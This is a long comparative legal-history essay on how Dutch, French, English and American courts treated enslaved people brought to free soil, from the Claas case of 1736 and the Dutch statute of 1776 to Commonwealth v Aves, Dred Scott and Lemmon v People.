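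The aldermen held that freedom gained in Amsterdam survived a return to Curaçao. Lord Stowell decided the opposite about Grace James in 1827. The comparison is inexact because the aldermen could have relied on Pot's gift of freedom alone, but according to the journal, they relied mainly on Snak's residence.

Four of the nine aldermen had been directors of the West or East India Company, and the other five had close relatives who had been. Only one alderman, Willem Sautijn, wanted a full hearing, and he had founded three plantations in Suriname two years earlier. Hempel did not appeal. Van Polanen concludes from this that everyone involved considered the outcome obvious when a master had brought his slave to the country himself.

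### Claas in the lower courts

Claas had never been to the Republic before, and Heijer had not allowed him to go. Because a slave could not sue in his own name, the court appointed Noordkerk to represent him. At a full hearing on 15 December 1735, Heijer's lawyer argued that under Roman law a slave did not become free by fleeing, and that freeing Claas would harm the colonies. Noordkerk cited Grotius, Groenewegen and five other jurists for the rule that everyone who came to the Netherlands was free "without distinction", and argued that custom had abolished the Roman law of slavery.

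The aldermen found for Claas on 31 January 1736, but this time Hempel appealed. On 23 March the Court of Holland, the province's court of appeal, reversed the decision and awarded Claas to Heijer. Dutch courts did not publish reasons, and no surviving record shows why the judges disagreed with the aldermen. Claas appealed the next day to the High Court of Holland, Zeeland and West-Friesland, the highest court for those provinces.

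The High Court's deliberations were secret, and a judge who disclosed them faced suspension and then dismissal. But the registrar kept minutes, and two judges, Johan van Bleiswijk and the president, Cornelis van Bynkershoek, kept private legal diaries. The three records agree on the main points.

### The High Court's reasoning

The judges began with a decision of 1531. A man whom a Portuguese merchant had bought in Spain ran away to the Low Countries. The merchant asked the president of the Great Council of Malines, then the supreme court for Holland, to arrest the man. The president refused because of a custom of personal freedom that people had observed there for several centuries.

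Petrus Gudelinus, the Flemish jurist who reported the case, did not think the man had become fully free. He thought the master could seize him again if he returned to Spain but had no power over him in the Low Countries, where courts recognised a foreign legal institution only if it existed in their own law. Stowell took much the same view of Grace James's owner in 1827. In 1772, Somerset's lawyers cited the part of the case that helped them.

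The High Court rejected Claas's claim in four steps:

1. The Malines decision protects a slave who flees from another realm. Claas had fled from one part of the States General's territory to another, so it did not cover him.
2. The custom of Amsterdam frees only slaves who come with their master's consent, and Heijer had not consented.
3. With no custom to apply, Roman law governs. The States General had also prescribed Roman law for slaves in an ordinance of 1629 on the conquered places in the West Indies.
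4. Under Roman law Claas had stolen himself and still belonged to Heijer.

The constitution of the Republic gives the first step some support. The States General had chartered the West India Company, could legislate for the colonies and were formally their highest court of appeal. Van Bleiswijk said that Claas would have come within the Malines case if he had fled from Spain. Oddly, this made a runaway from a Spanish colony safer in Amsterdam than one from a Dutch colony. Lord Hardwicke reasoned similarly in Pearne v Lisle (1749) when he treated the British empire as having one law. But membership of the same realm shows only that Claas could not use the Malines case. It does not show that the law of Curaçao followed him to a city with its own custom, so the judges also needed the second step.

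That step depends on the words "come into or are brought within". Read literally, they cover slaves who arrive by themselves as well as those brought by someone else. The High Court read "come" as adding nothing to "are brought" and took both to assume the master's consent. The best textual argument for this reading is that the rest of the chapter lets a slave summon a master who is making him serve against his will, which fits a master living in Amsterdam better than one in Curaçao. But the sentence that declares slaves free does not mention consent, and Noordkerk's jurists made no exception for runaways. High courts of the time habitually read local customs narrowly, but as van Polanen points out, a narrow, literal reading could have favoured Claas just as easily.

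The judges therefore probably had another reason. Adriaan de Grande, who presented the case to his colleagues, said that the West Indian colonies could not be cultivated without slaves and that the court should give slaves no reason to escape. Bynkershoek recorded the fear that others would hide in ships as Claas had done and "walk around freely" in the Republic. The aldermen had heard the same argument and freed Claas anyway. This concern explains why the judges, who could have read the custom either way, read it as they did, though it is not evidence of what the custom meant.

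The third step is the weakest. Groenewegen had written that slavery was obsolete in Holland, and if he was right, the Roman rules on runaways had lapsed with it and could not fill a gap in the custom. The ordinance of 1629 applied to the West Indies, so using it against a man in an Amsterdam jail raises the same difficulty as Estwick's use of the British act of 1732, which made people property only within the plantations. Under the express-authority rule, Heijer should have lost, because no law plainly gave her power over Claas in Holland.

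Van Bleiswijk wrote in his diary that the air of the Republic did not excuse Claas's crime, that Claas was both a thief and stolen goods, and that "our Republic is not an asylum for thieves". He added that anyone, citizen or foreigner, could reclaim property there. On this view, Claas's owner needed only the ordinary rules for recovering goods, much as Estwick would later argue for Steuart.

On 3 July 1736 the High Court ordered Claas back to Curaçao on the first ship. Van der Velden writes that a West India Company ship took him there. Van Polanen found no proof that he sailed but thinks it very likely.

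### The statute of 23 May 1776

The question arose again when several enslaved people who had already been to the Republic petitioned the States General, in 1771 and 1773, for papers confirming their freedom. Both times the States General answered that they needed none, because they had become free by setting foot on Dutch soil. The Society of Suriname, which ran that colony, asked whether this applied to everyone in the same position. The States General appointed a commission, which led to a statute of eight articles.

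In the statute's preamble, which Holzmann (2022) quotes at length in *Geschichte der Sklaverei in der niederländischen Republik*, the States General conceded as an undoubted truth that the distinction between free and unfree people had ended in the Republic centuries before. But they held that this truth could not apply in every respect to "Negro and other slaves" from the colonies. They treated keeping a slave as part of the owner's own liberty, explaining that owners would otherwise often lose their lawful property against their will, and that this would be a greater violation of the inborn freedom of the Republic's inhabitants.

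The statute changed each group's position as follows. The middle column is based on the High Court's ruling, Snak's case and the replies to the two petitions.

| Who had come from the colonies | Before 1776 | Under the statute |
|---|---|---|
| A runaway | Still the owner's property | Still the owner's property, and the owner may reclaim him at any time |
| Someone the owner brought but did not free | Free on arrival | The owner's for six months, or twelve with an extension, and free after that |
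| Someone the owner brought and lawfully freed | Free | Free while in the Republic |
| Someone from a mortgaged plantation | No separate rule known | The plantation's creditors may have him sent back, even if the owner has freed him |

The rule in the last row, from article 7, undid much of the rest. Almost every plantation in Suriname had a mortgage, as van der Velden notes, and the people who worked on it were part of the security. The French edict of 1716 was milder on this point because it barred an owner's creditors from seizing slaves in France.

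The rule on runaways in article 2 came from Claas's case, which lawyers had described to the States General, but the six-month period was new. Van Polanen argues that until 1776 everyone knew that a slave whose master had brought him to the Republic was free. On this view, the States General could help owners only by passing a law, and they knowingly took away an existing right when they did so. Earlier historians had assumed that the States General were settling an open question.

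Friedrich Wilhelm Pestel, a professor at Leiden, denied in 1782 that any such right had existed. He said the common belief that Dutch air freed slaves rested on jurists who copied one another and perhaps on some old judgments, none of which made it law. The state guaranteed owners their slaves in the colonies, so in his view owners kept their right to them in Europe until a new law took it away. Wallace had made the same assumption in arguing for Steuart.

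Pestel's view is hard to reconcile with the statute. If owners had already held a secure right in Europe, a preamble admitting that everyone in the Republic was free would have been a strange way to protect it. The two replies of the 1770s also came from the Republic's own legislature, not from jurists copying one another. Van Polanen also takes the absence of Snak's case from the legal handbooks as a sign that it was too obvious to mention. This argument is weaker, because a city court's summary ruling without published reasons could easily have escaped notice. On the whole, Van Polanen is more convincing than Pestel about slaves whose masters brought them, while Pestel's doubts have more force for runaways, whose claim the High Court had rejected forty years earlier.

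The French Crown also worsened the position of slaves at home, in 1738 and again in 1777, so the claim that only the Dutch did so goes too far.

The statute is the clearest Dutch example of the express legal authority for slavery that Mansfield had told the West India merchants to seek from Parliament in 1772. According to Holzmann, it was meant to give owners from the West Indian colonies a legal basis for keeping their property. It specified whom it covered, applied on the Republic's own soil, fixed how long the owner's power lasted and gave him a means of recovering runaways. The colonial government announced it to the planters in a single printed sheet, which the Short-Title Catalogue Netherlands lists under Paramaribo, Suriname's capital, for 1776.

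The written grant also limited the owners. A master who kept a servant in Amsterdam beyond the permitted time lost him, regardless of Roman property law. If the statute covered only the West Indian colonies, as its first article suggests, someone a master brought from Batavia in the East Indies could still have relied on the old custom.

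## The positive-law rule in American courts, from Commonwealth v Aves to Dred Scott

The United States had no equivalent of the Dutch statute of 1776, which fixed how long an owner's power lasted after a voyage from the colonies. Each state decided whether to allow slavery, owners moved between states with the people they held, and the federal Constitution dealt only with runaways. American judges therefore used the positive-law principle mainly to decide which law applied where. If slavery depends on the law of a particular place, an owner who takes a slave somewhere without such a law loses his power there. Several Southern courts accepted this reasoning for about thirty years.

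### Southern courts that freed people for living on free soil

Most of these cases depended on the Northwest Ordinance of 1787, in which Congress banned slavery in the territory that later became Ohio, Indiana, Illinois and their neighbours. An early example is *Harry v. Decker*, which the Mississippi Supreme Court decided in 1818. John Decker had taken three people from Virginia to the area around Vincennes, Indiana, in 1784. They stayed there until July 1816, a few weeks after Indiana adopted a constitution that also banned slavery. According to *A Different Kind of Bicentennial Looms*, Decker reached Natchez by river later that year and sold at least twenty-eight people "as slaves for life". Harry and his companions escaped and sued.

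A jury found for the petitioners, and the defendants asked for a new trial. They argued that Virginia's cession of the territory to the United States had secured the settlers' existing property, and that the ordinance and the constitution could not take away a vested right. The court answered that both documents plainly excluded slavery. It added that in case of doubt a court should lean towards liberty, because the owner's right came only from local law while the petitioners had a natural right. Slavery, it said, "exists and can only exist, through municipal regulations", meaning domestic law. The opinion does not name Somerset's case, and the principle was only a fallback because the court thought the texts clear, but a court in a cotton state had still adopted Mansfield's view of where slavery comes from.

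Missouri went further in 1824. Phebe Whitesides and her husband had taken a woman named Winny to Illinois in about 1795 and lived there for three or four years before moving to Missouri. (They came from "Carolina" according to the case as quoted by the blogger elektratig (2007) in *Winny v. Whitesides I*, but from Kentucky according to the Missouri State Archives.) Winny sued for assault, battery and false imprisonment. Tompkins reports in *Winny v. Whitesides* that the defence was simply that she was a slave, in which case holding her was no wrong. The trial judge told the jurors to find for her if they believed that the Whitesides had meant to make Illinois their home, and they awarded her $167.50.

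The Missouri Supreme Court upheld the verdict. It held that an owner who settled in the territory with a slave had by that act declared the slave free, and that moving to Missouri did not revive the owner's right. Lord Stowell decided the opposite three years later in Grace James's case. The Missouri rule also differed from the free-soil maxim, because it depended on the owner's residence rather than the slave's arrival. In *La Grange v. Chouteau* (1828), the same court refused to free a man whose connection with Illinois was looser, though it warned that an owner who contrived his residence to evade the ordinance would lose his title. By then, as the judges noted in *Milly v. Smith*, Missouri courts had often freed people because of an owner's residence.

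Judges in Kentucky and Louisiana also called slavery a creation of local law. A Louisiana court held that an owner who took a slave to France had freed her and could not enslave her again.

Slave states accepted this rule, despite its close association with abolitionists, because it did their citizens little harm. An owner lost a slave only if he chose to take that person to live on free soil, and a Louisiana court observed that the principle "acts only on the willing". The rule also left slavery within those states untouched, as Mansfield's judgment had in Jamaica.

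The tolerance ended as the quarrel between North and South grew worse. In 1852 the Missouri Supreme Court abandoned the line of cases that began with *Winny* and refused to free Dred Scott, remarking that times had changed. In *Mitchell v. Wells* (1859), the Mississippi Supreme Court held that freedom and citizenship conferred elsewhere gave a person no rights in Mississippi, even as a matter of comity, a court's voluntary respect for the law of another state or country. The claimant was a free woman living in Ohio who sought a watch, a bed and some money that her white father had left her in his will. Justice Harris asked whether Mississippi would also have to honour Ohio's grant of citizenship to an orangutan. In his view, a free state could not make other states recognise a person's freedom, just as a slave state could not make them recognise slavery.

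### Commonwealth v Aves (1836)

In 1836 Mary Slater of New Orleans visited her father, Thomas Aves, in Boston with a six-year-old girl named Med. Slater fell ill and left the child in her father's care, according to the encyclopaedia entry *Commonwealth v. Aves*. The Boston Female Anti-Slavery Society learned of this and arranged a habeas corpus petition. Med had not run away. The Slaters had not moved to Massachusetts either, so Winny's rule, which required residence, would not have helped her.

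Benjamin Curtis, a young lawyer, represented Aves. *American Constitutionalism* (Gillman, Graber and Whittington, 2013) reprints part of his argument. He deliberately claimed only that a visitor could restrain a slave in order to take her home. International law, he said, generally recognised a person's status under the law of her permanent home, and Louisiana was a partner in a union on which the peace of Massachusetts depended, not a foreign country. He noted that New York, Pennsylvania and other free states had passed laws allowing slaveholders to visit with their slaves. Ellis Loring replied for the child that comity depends on the consent of nations and on reciprocity, and that neither existed here. He said that Massachusetts had no slaves for whom it could ask the same favour, and that South Carolina jailed free Black sailors from the North while their ships were in port.

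Lemuel Shaw, the chief justice of Massachusetts, decided for Med. The reasoning of Shaw, in *Commonwealth v. Aves*, runs as follows:

1. The state's constitution of 1780 declared all men born free and equal, and so abolished slavery in Massachusetts.
2. Slavery is contrary to natural right, as Mansfield held, and can exist only by positive law. But the law of nations does not forbid it, so other states may establish it within their own borders.
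3. Massachusetts must respect what owners do within those borders. Its courts would even enforce a promissory note given in New Orleans for the price of a slave.
4. The maxim that personal property follows its owner everywhere covers only things that all nations treat as property. A local law can apply the rules of property to human beings, but it cannot make them property generally.
5. Comity cannot fill the gap. If it did, visitors could exercise an owner's powers in Massachusetts for any period short of settling there.
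6. The Constitution's clause on runaways is an exception, and a court must keep it to its plain words. They cover a slave who escapes, not one whom the owner brings.

No law therefore authorised anyone to hold Med. Because she was too young to choose for herself, the court placed her in temporary custody until a guardian could be appointed.

The fourth step best explains why slavery stopped at the border when other property did not. A Louisianan's trunk remained his in Boston because Massachusetts also recognised property in trunks. Shaw observed that if the maxim applied to everything any state chose to call property, slavery in one place would spread to every place where an owner took his slaves. This answered the English planters more directly than anyone had before. Samuel Estwick had argued in 1772 that property, once lawfully created, lasts until an equal authority ends it. On Shaw's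 reasoning, the property had never existed outside the jurisdiction that created it.

Shaw kept his holding narrow. He said that a slave in Massachusetts became free less because the soil altered her status than because no law there warranted her detention. He thought it followed that a slave who willingly returned home would be a slave again, and he cited Stowell, but he did not rule on the point. He also left open the case of an owner who merely passed through a free state on the way to another slave state. Abolitionist newspapers ignored these limits. The *Vermont Telegraph*, in a passage preserved by The Liberator Files, announced that any slave who came to a free state with the master's consent was free the moment his feet touched the soil.

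Shaw's definition of positive law mattered as much to the later debate. It covered custom as well as statute, and any other rule that draws its force from acquiescence or enactment rather than from natural justice. He needed this broad a definition because he believed slavery had "crept in" to colonial Massachusetts by custom, without any law to establish it.

Shaw may have been wrong about Massachusetts. He described the colony's 1641 law as forbidding bond slavery except for captives taken in just wars and people sentenced for crimes. The law also excepted strangers who sold themselves "or are sold to us", which comes close to authorising the purchase of Africans. The omission does not affect the result in Med's case, but it weakens the most influential American statement that slavery could begin without legislation.

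### The constitutional clause on runaways

Under Article IV of the Constitution, a person "held to service or labor in one State, under the laws thereof" who escaped into another state did not become free by that state's law, and the state had to deliver the runaway to whoever was owed the labour. A 1793 act of Congress let owners seize the people they claimed and prove their title before a judge or magistrate. French and Dutch legislators made similar exceptions for runaways, but the American clause also bound states that had abolished slavery, and those states could not repeal the clause on their own.

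Massachusetts had already applied the exception for runaways. A Virginia owner's agent had seized a runaway in New Bedford, and the state's highest court decided the case, *Commonwealth versus Camillus Griffith*, in 1823. Chief Justice Parker upheld the Fugitive Slave Act of 1793 for the court, and Thatcher dissented. Aves's side tried to use this exception as evidence of a general principle. According to MDAH's *Stone Collection*, a Mississippi archive catalogue, they argued that because reaching a free state did not free runaways, coming to Massachusetts did not free Med either.

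Shaw drew the opposite conclusion. The states had negotiated the clause to settle how far one state's slave law could operate inside another, so he presumed that they had chosen its words carefully and meant nothing beyond them. He supported this with the French edict of 1716, under which a master who neglected the formalities lost his slave. He thought that in both countries, anyone who relied on an exception to freedom had to fall clearly within it.

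Shaw was just as strict when the exception for runaways applied. He rejected the objection that a promise to return them was void because it was contrary to natural right, replying that independent nations could make the same promise by treaty. In 1851 he refused to release Thomas Sims, and federal officers returned Sims to slavery in Georgia. The positive-law rule had protected Med because no law supported her owner, but it did not help Sims because federal law supported his. Levy (1986), in *Commonwealth v. Aves 18 Pickering (Mass.) 193 (1836)*, calls Med's case the nation's leading decision on visitors' slaves, a category that did not include runaways like Sims.

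### The reply from custom and the general law of property

Southern lawyers answered the positive-law rule with two arguments that they often did not distinguish. They argued that slavery had begun by custom, so nobody needed to produce a founding statute. They also argued that slaves were property like any other, and that the general law of property protected the owner's rights in them wherever the owner went.

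In *Neal v. Farmer* (1851), a Georgia slave owner sued a man for damages for killing a slave. The defendant argued that the killing was a felony at common law, which would have blocked the suit because Georgia did not let the victim of a felony sue until the state had prosecuted. Judge Nisbet of the Georgia Supreme Court rejected this defence because slavery had never been part of the common law. He said that villeinage was a different status and had become obsolete, and that England had never had "pure slavery". He accepted that Mansfield had settled the matter for England.

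In his account, Georgia was different because colonial slavery rested on usage under the law of nations, which tolerated the slave trade, and on acts of Parliament that encouraged it. He pointed out that Britain had done much to stock the colonies with slaves and had overruled colonies that tried to stop the imports.

Nisbet then criticised the free states' treatment of visitors. Mansfield and Shaw were both willing to enforce a contract for the price of a slave, and Nisbet asked why, if that was not immoral, it was immoral to hand over the slave. He thought that returning someone for immediate removal would not establish slavery in Massachusetts, and that the ordinary remedies for recovering property should apply to slaves.

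This is the best point in the opinion, because a court that enforces the price does treat the sale as lawful. But the first request requires the court to make one trader pay another for a completed sale, while the second requires it to use force against a person who has broken none of its laws. Mansfield had drawn the same distinction when he said that the object of the inquiry in Somerset's case was the slave himself.

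Nisbet also held that, although usage was enough to give a master his rights, any protection for the slave's life had to come from "positive enactments", because the common law could not apply to "an institution which it would destroy". Mansfield had done the opposite, presuming the captive's freedom and requiring positive law for the master's power.

Travelling owners could not rely on custom alone to hold slaves in Boston. Shaw had already accepted custom as positive law, and a Georgia custom had no more force there than a Georgia statute. Owners needed the argument from general property law, which treated a slave like any other movable property, such as a trunk. That argument is circular without some further reason to think a person can be property. Thomas Cobb, a Georgia lawyer who published a treatise on the law of slavery in 1858, tried to supply one by arguing that natural law permitted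 the enslavement of Black people.

### Senator Mason's admission

In August 1850 the Senate debated a harsher fugitive slave bill, written by James Mason of Virginia. An amendment would have made the claimant prove, among other things, that slavery was established in the state from which the person had fled. According to the *Congressional Globe*, Mason objected that if this meant proving that slavery existed under a law then in force, no slave state could produce such proof. He knew of no state where slavery was "established by positive law", and he added that none needed such a law.

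Lysander Spooner, a Massachusetts lawyer, argued in *The Unconstitutionality of Slavery* (1845) that American slavery had never been legal. Colonial charters required colonial laws to agree with the law of England as far as circumstances allowed. Spooner reasoned that Somerset's case showed English law did not permit slavery, so the colonial slave laws had always been void. Estwick had started from a similar requirement and reached the opposite conclusion.

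Spooner added Chief Justice John Marshall's 1805 rule that judges should not assume a legislature intended to infringe fundamental rights unless it said so with "irresistible clearness". The Constitution nowhere used the word slave, and Spooner thought that "service or labor" due to another naturally described the work that apprentices and indentured servants owed under a contract. He reprinted Mason's remarks in *A Defence for Fugitive Slaves* (1850). If no state had established slavery by law, nobody was held "under the laws thereof", and the clause on runaways did not apply to any slaves.

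Few lawyers accepted all of Spooner's argument. Wendell Phillips, a fellow abolitionist, published a long reply in 1847, arguing that the Constitution did protect slavery and that honest people should therefore refuse to support it. Phillips had the stronger case about how the framers and their contemporaries understood the Constitution. Spooner's theory about the charters also has to explain why the Crown, which could disallow colonial laws, let the slave codes stand for a century. And he used only half of what Senator Mason said, leaving out Mason's view that custom was law enough. Someone who accepts the broad definition of positive law in Med's case can agree with Mason's facts and still think slavery was legal in Virginia.

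But Mason's admission weakens the case of an owner who must satisfy the express-authority rule, which resembles Spooner's maxim about irresistible clearness. A practice nobody enacted can hardly meet that rule, so it matters whether Mason had his history right.

### Early Virginia as a test

Virginia, Mason's own state, is a fair place to check, since it had enslaved Africans earlier than any other English mainland colony and later had the largest enslaved population. The first recorded group arrived in 1619, when the colony had no law on their status. Van Cleve notes that even in the eighteenth century it was unclear whether colonial slavery rested on English statutes, the royal prerogative, the common law or some mixture of these.

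| Year | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1640 | The colony's highest court orders John Punch, a Black runaway, to serve for life, but adds only four years to the terms of the two Europeans who fled with him |
| 1656 | A committee of the Assembly supports Elizabeth Key, whose mother was enslaved, because under the common law the child of a free father should be free |
| 1662 | The Assembly, noting "doubts" about the children of English fathers and Black mothers, enacts that children follow the mother's condition |
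| 1667 | The Assembly enacts that baptism does not free a slave |
| 1670 | The Assembly enacts that non-Christian servants who arrive by ship are slaves for life |
| 1682 and 1705 | The Assembly redefines and widens the group of people whom it treats as slaves |

The record supports the argument that slavery began by custom. Virginians were holding some Africans for life long before any statute authorised it, and the legislators who passed the acts of the 1660s assumed that slaves already existed. Punch's sentence is weaker evidence than it looks, because the court imposed lifelong service as a punishment and so presumably thought he did not already owe it.

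The record favours the view that slavery needed legislation. Slavery based on custom had gaps that tended to let people go free. Key won her freedom under English rules that gave a child the father's status, and six years later the Assembly changed the rule. It then ended baptism as a way to gain freedom. By 1670 Virginia had a statute expressly defining who was a slave for life, the kind of law Mason told the Senate he did not know of.

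Mason's claim is defensible only if he meant laws then in force. A Virginia act of 1785 confined slavery to people who were already slaves and the descendants of the women among them. A claimant in 1850 would have had to trace the person's maternal line back to the colonial acts, and few owners could have done that before a jury.

The custom was also young. Only fifty-one years separated the arrivals of 1619 from the act of 1670, far short of the immemorial usage that the newspaper text of Mansfield's judgment required. Georgia's history does not support the argument either, because slavery became lawful there only when someone with power to make law permitted it. As Nisbet himself recounts, the colony's founders prohibited slaves, and the ban lasted until 1751, when the Trustees who governed Georgia legalised their introduction under authority from the Crown.

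### Dred Scott v Sandford (1857)

An army surgeon took Dred Scott from Missouri to a fort in Illinois and then to Fort Snelling, in territory where Congress had prohibited slavery. Scott lived on free soil for about four years. In 1836, the Missouri Supreme Court had freed a woman named Rachel whose owner, an army officer, had also kept her at Fort Snelling. The same court refused to free Scott in 1852. He then sued in federal court, and the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against him by seven votes to two.

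Chief Justice Roger Taney held that Congress had no power to keep slavery out of the territories. He said that the right of property in a slave was "distinctly and expressly affirmed in the Constitution", citing the clause that protected the importation of slaves until 1808 and the clause about runaways. He argued that since the Constitution did not distinguish slaves from other property, no court could do so, and that the federal government's only power over this property was to protect it.

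Taney in effect accepted Mansfield's rule that slavery needs positive law and claimed that the Constitution supplied it. If he had been right, that law would have applied throughout the territories.

The text does not support Taney. Both clauses refer to persons, and neither calls anyone property. The clause on runaways describes a person held to labour in one state "under the laws thereof", which places the source of the obligation in state law. James Madison's notes record that the framers adopted this wording on 15 September 1787 in place of a phrase about people "legally" held to service, because some delegates feared that the earlier phrase would suggest that slavery was legal "in a moral view". Taney was right that the Constitution protected slaveholders' interests in several ways, but promising to return someone whom another state's law treats as owned is different from declaring that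 person property everywhere. Abraham Lincoln made much the same criticism in New York in February 1860.

Justice John Campbell of Alabama, who agreed with the result, addressed Somerset's case. He argued that the older public law of Europe had let a lord reclaim his bondsman wherever he found him, and cited a decree of Charlemagne. He then quoted Mansfield at length and treated the judgment as a ruling about what the domestic law of England would tolerate. On this reading it had no authority over Missouri, whose law he thought should decide whether Scott's travels had changed his status.

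Campbell was right that Mansfield had ruled only on English law. But if each place decides for itself whether to recognise slavery, it is hard to see why Congress, which governed the territories, could not decide for them. Campbell avoided this problem by reading Congress's power over the territories very narrowly, so his conclusion depends on that reading and hardly at all on his criticism of Mansfield.

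Benjamin Curtis, who had argued for Med's owner in 1836, was now a justice, and he dissented. He wrote that slavery, being contrary to natural right, "is created only by municipal law", and cited the Constitution's words "under the laws thereof" in support. He then asked what Taney's right would consist of in practice, since slave codes differed. One might let a master kill a slave with impunity, another might punish cruelty, and a third might leave the master only the right to the slave's labour. If an owner took a slave from Virginia to a territory with no slave code, no law there would define the owner's powers. Curtis asked whether the law of Virginia would go with that owner, and the law of Louisiana with a neighbour from Louisiana.

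This develops Mansfield's worry in 1772 about the consequences of adopting colonial slavery. It is the strongest argument in the case against treating enslaved people as ordinary property. Owning a horse needs few special rules because the horse has no claims for the law to settle, but owning a person cannot work without laws on whether he can marry, testify, keep his earnings or resist a beating.

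Curtis also thought that Scott had become free by marrying at Fort Snelling with his master's consent, since a lawful marriage was inconsistent with being someone's property. Under the French edict of 1716, a slave who married with his master's consent also became free.

### Lemmon v People (1860)

New York's courts dealt with the case Shaw had left open. In November 1852 Jonathan and Juliet Lemmon of Virginia were moving to Texas with eight enslaved people. They stopped in New York City only because it was a convenient place to change to a ship for New Orleans. While they were there, Louis Napoleon, a free Black man active in helping runaways, obtained a writ of habeas corpus for the eight.

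Judge Elijah Paine freed all eight enslaved people. The Lemmons' lawyers had relied on a traveller's right, under the law of nations, to pass through a friendly country with his property. Paine answered that this right covered only what the law of nature recognised as property. New Yorkers raised about $5,000 to compensate the Lemmons, and the eight left for Canada. Virginia still paid to continue the appeal for the sake of the principle.

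The Court of Appeals, New York's highest court, affirmed the decision in March 1860 by five votes to three. Judge Hiram Denio had firmer legal ground than Mansfield or Shaw because New York's statutes freed any slave whom an owner brought into the state. In 1841 the legislature had repealed an exception that let visitors keep their slaves for up to nine months. Denio therefore did not have to decide what followed from the absence of a statute, or how much comity a court owed to Virginia, since the legislature had withdrawn that comity.

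Charles O'Conor, for the Lemmons, argued that slavery was not contrary to natural law and that the Constitution entitled citizens of one state to carry their property through another. The majority held that the constitutional guarantee of equal privileges gave visiting Virginians the same rights as New Yorkers, and no New Yorker could own a slave. This avoided Dred Scott, which concerned the powers of Congress in the territories, but it did not refute Taney's premise that the Constitution affirmed property in slaves. The Supreme Court could later have used that premise to hold that free states had to let slaveholders bring their slaves through. Virginia expected to take the case there, but the Civil War began before the justices could hear it, and the Thirteenth Amendment settled the question by abolishing slavery in 1865.

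## What the rulings share and where they differ

By 1865 judges in England, Scotland, France, the Dutch Republic and the United States had ruled on enslaved people who reached places without slavery. Their rulings are hard to compare because the facts varied so much. Somerset was in irons on a ship when the court took up his case, Grace James had already gone back to Antigua, and Claas had arrived as a stowaway. Applying each ruling to the same invented case makes the differences easier to see.

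Suppose an owner brings an enslaved servant from a colony to Europe. After five months she refuses to leave. Later she goes back to the colony of her own accord. In a variant, she hides on a ship and arrives in Europe without her owner's consent. For the American cases, a free state or territory takes the place of Europe.

### One servant under every ruling

| Ruling or law | Brought by her owner, she refuses to leave | She later goes back | She stowed away |
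|---|---|---|---|
| Yorke-Talbot opinion (1729) | The owner may make her return | Still a slave | Still a slave |
| Paris: Boucaux (1738), Furcy (1843) | Free, with back wages | Still free | Probably free |
| French regions that had registered the royal laws of 1716 and 1738 | The owner may make her return if his papers are in order | Still a slave | Still a slave |
| Dutch courts: Snak (1735), Claas (1736) | Free | Still free | The owner may reclaim her |
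| Dutch statute of 1776 | The owner may make her return, because six months have not passed | Still a slave | The owner may reclaim her |
| England: Somerset (1772) | The owner may not remove her, but she may still owe him service | Not decided | Probably as if he had brought her |
| Scotland: Knight (1778) | She owes no service and he may not remove her | Not decided | Probably as if he had brought her |
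| England: Forbes (1824), Grace (1827) | Free while she stays | A slave again | Free while under English law |
| Missouri: Winny (1824) | Free only if the owner had settled there | Still free if he had settled | Probably not free |
| Massachusetts: Aves (1836) | Free to leave him | Probably a slave again | The owner may reclaim her if she fled from another state |
| New York: Lemmon (1860) | Free by statute | Not decided | The owner may reclaim her if she fled from another state |
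| Taney's opinion in Dred Scott (1857) | The owner keeps her in any federal territory | Still a slave | The owner may reclaim her |

"Probably" marks the places where a court's reasons point to an answer but the court never ruled on those facts.

Owners who had brought the servant themselves usually lost. In Europe, those who won relied on a written law. The exception was the Yorke-Talbot opinion, which favored owners without one but bound no court. The length of the servant's stay matters only because of those laws. In Amsterdam, she would have been free after seven months if her owner had obtained no extension. In Nantes, he could have kept her for three years to learn a trade, but the Crown would have confiscated her if he kept her longer.

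Almost everywhere except Britain, an enslaved woman who stowed away was in a worse legal position than one who travelled with her owner. An anonymous Dutch commentary of 1778, quoted by van Polanen, states that all slaves who come to the country are free at once, but then excludes those who fled from the colonies. France and the United States made similar exceptions. These make sense if the owner gives up his right by choosing to travel with her, as the Louisiana court assumed, but less sense if the only question is whether a local law supports his power, because that law is missing however she arrived.

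Wallace had warned in 1772 that slaves might free themselves by crossing into a neighbouring country. Spanish Florida had attracted runaways from the British colonies since the late seventeenth century because it freed them. Van Cleve thinks that after Somerset's case these runaways became free under English law as well, so the colonists had no basis for reclaiming them or seeking compensation. Mansfield decided nothing about Florida, but the judges in Forbes v Cochrane reasoned in much the same way about people who had fled Florida.

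The courts disagreed most about her return to the colony, and few of them had a case quite like hers. Someone had tricked Snak into going back to Curaçao. Furcy had not been to France before he sued, and his claim rested on his mother's journey. Winny's owners had lived in Illinois for years. Grace James's case is the closest, and she lost. But the Dutch States General told petitioners in the 1770s that their earlier visits had made them free, which is good evidence for the opposite view.

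Long before Stowell held that Grace's freedom was only temporary, Petrus Gudelinus had said the same of the man who fled from Spain to the Low Countries. His former colleague Paulus Christinaeus reported that Gudelinus also held this view of slaves who went from Spain to France, where the Paris court decided otherwise in 1843.

### Three rules

The results fit three different rules:

1. The narrow rule: the owner may not remove her from the country by force.
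2. The express-authority rule: courts enforce no ownership of a person unless a law plainly grants it.
3. The broad rule: she is free as soon as she arrives, and she stays free wherever she goes afterwards.

All three rulings bar an owner from forcing an enslaved woman onto a ship unless a statute allows it. They differ on whether he can make her work without pay while she is in Europe, and on what happens if she goes back.

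The best support for the narrow rule is Mansfield's remark in 1785 that Somerset's case had decided only that a master could not carry his slave out of England by force. Van Cleve calls this technically correct but incomplete. He argues that Mansfield had also held that English law governed every part of Somerset's status, and that any force a master used in England had to be lawful there. Van Cleve asks whether selling a slave in England would not also be a "high act of dominion", the phrase Mansfield used for what Steuart had done. The same could be said of locking her in an attic to make her work. The narrow rule does not explain why an owner needs the authority of English law to force a slave out of the country but not to confine her within it.

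Each of Dunning's examples of forced service had its own statute, as Davy pointed out in court, and none of those statutes covered a servant from Virginia. This answers a possible defense of the narrow rule, that English law already let masters confine some servants and so allowed confinement in an attic but not on a ship.

The express-authority rule explains more of the rulings in the table than either of the other rules. It explains why owners lost in London and Boston and won where the Dutch statute or a registered French law supported them. It also matches the reasons given by Mansfield, Shaw, Holroyd and the Mississippi court that freed Harry. Claas's case is the clearest ruling against it, because the High Court sent him back under Roman rules that may have lapsed in Holland. Stowell's judgment counts partly against it, because he put the burden of proof on James.

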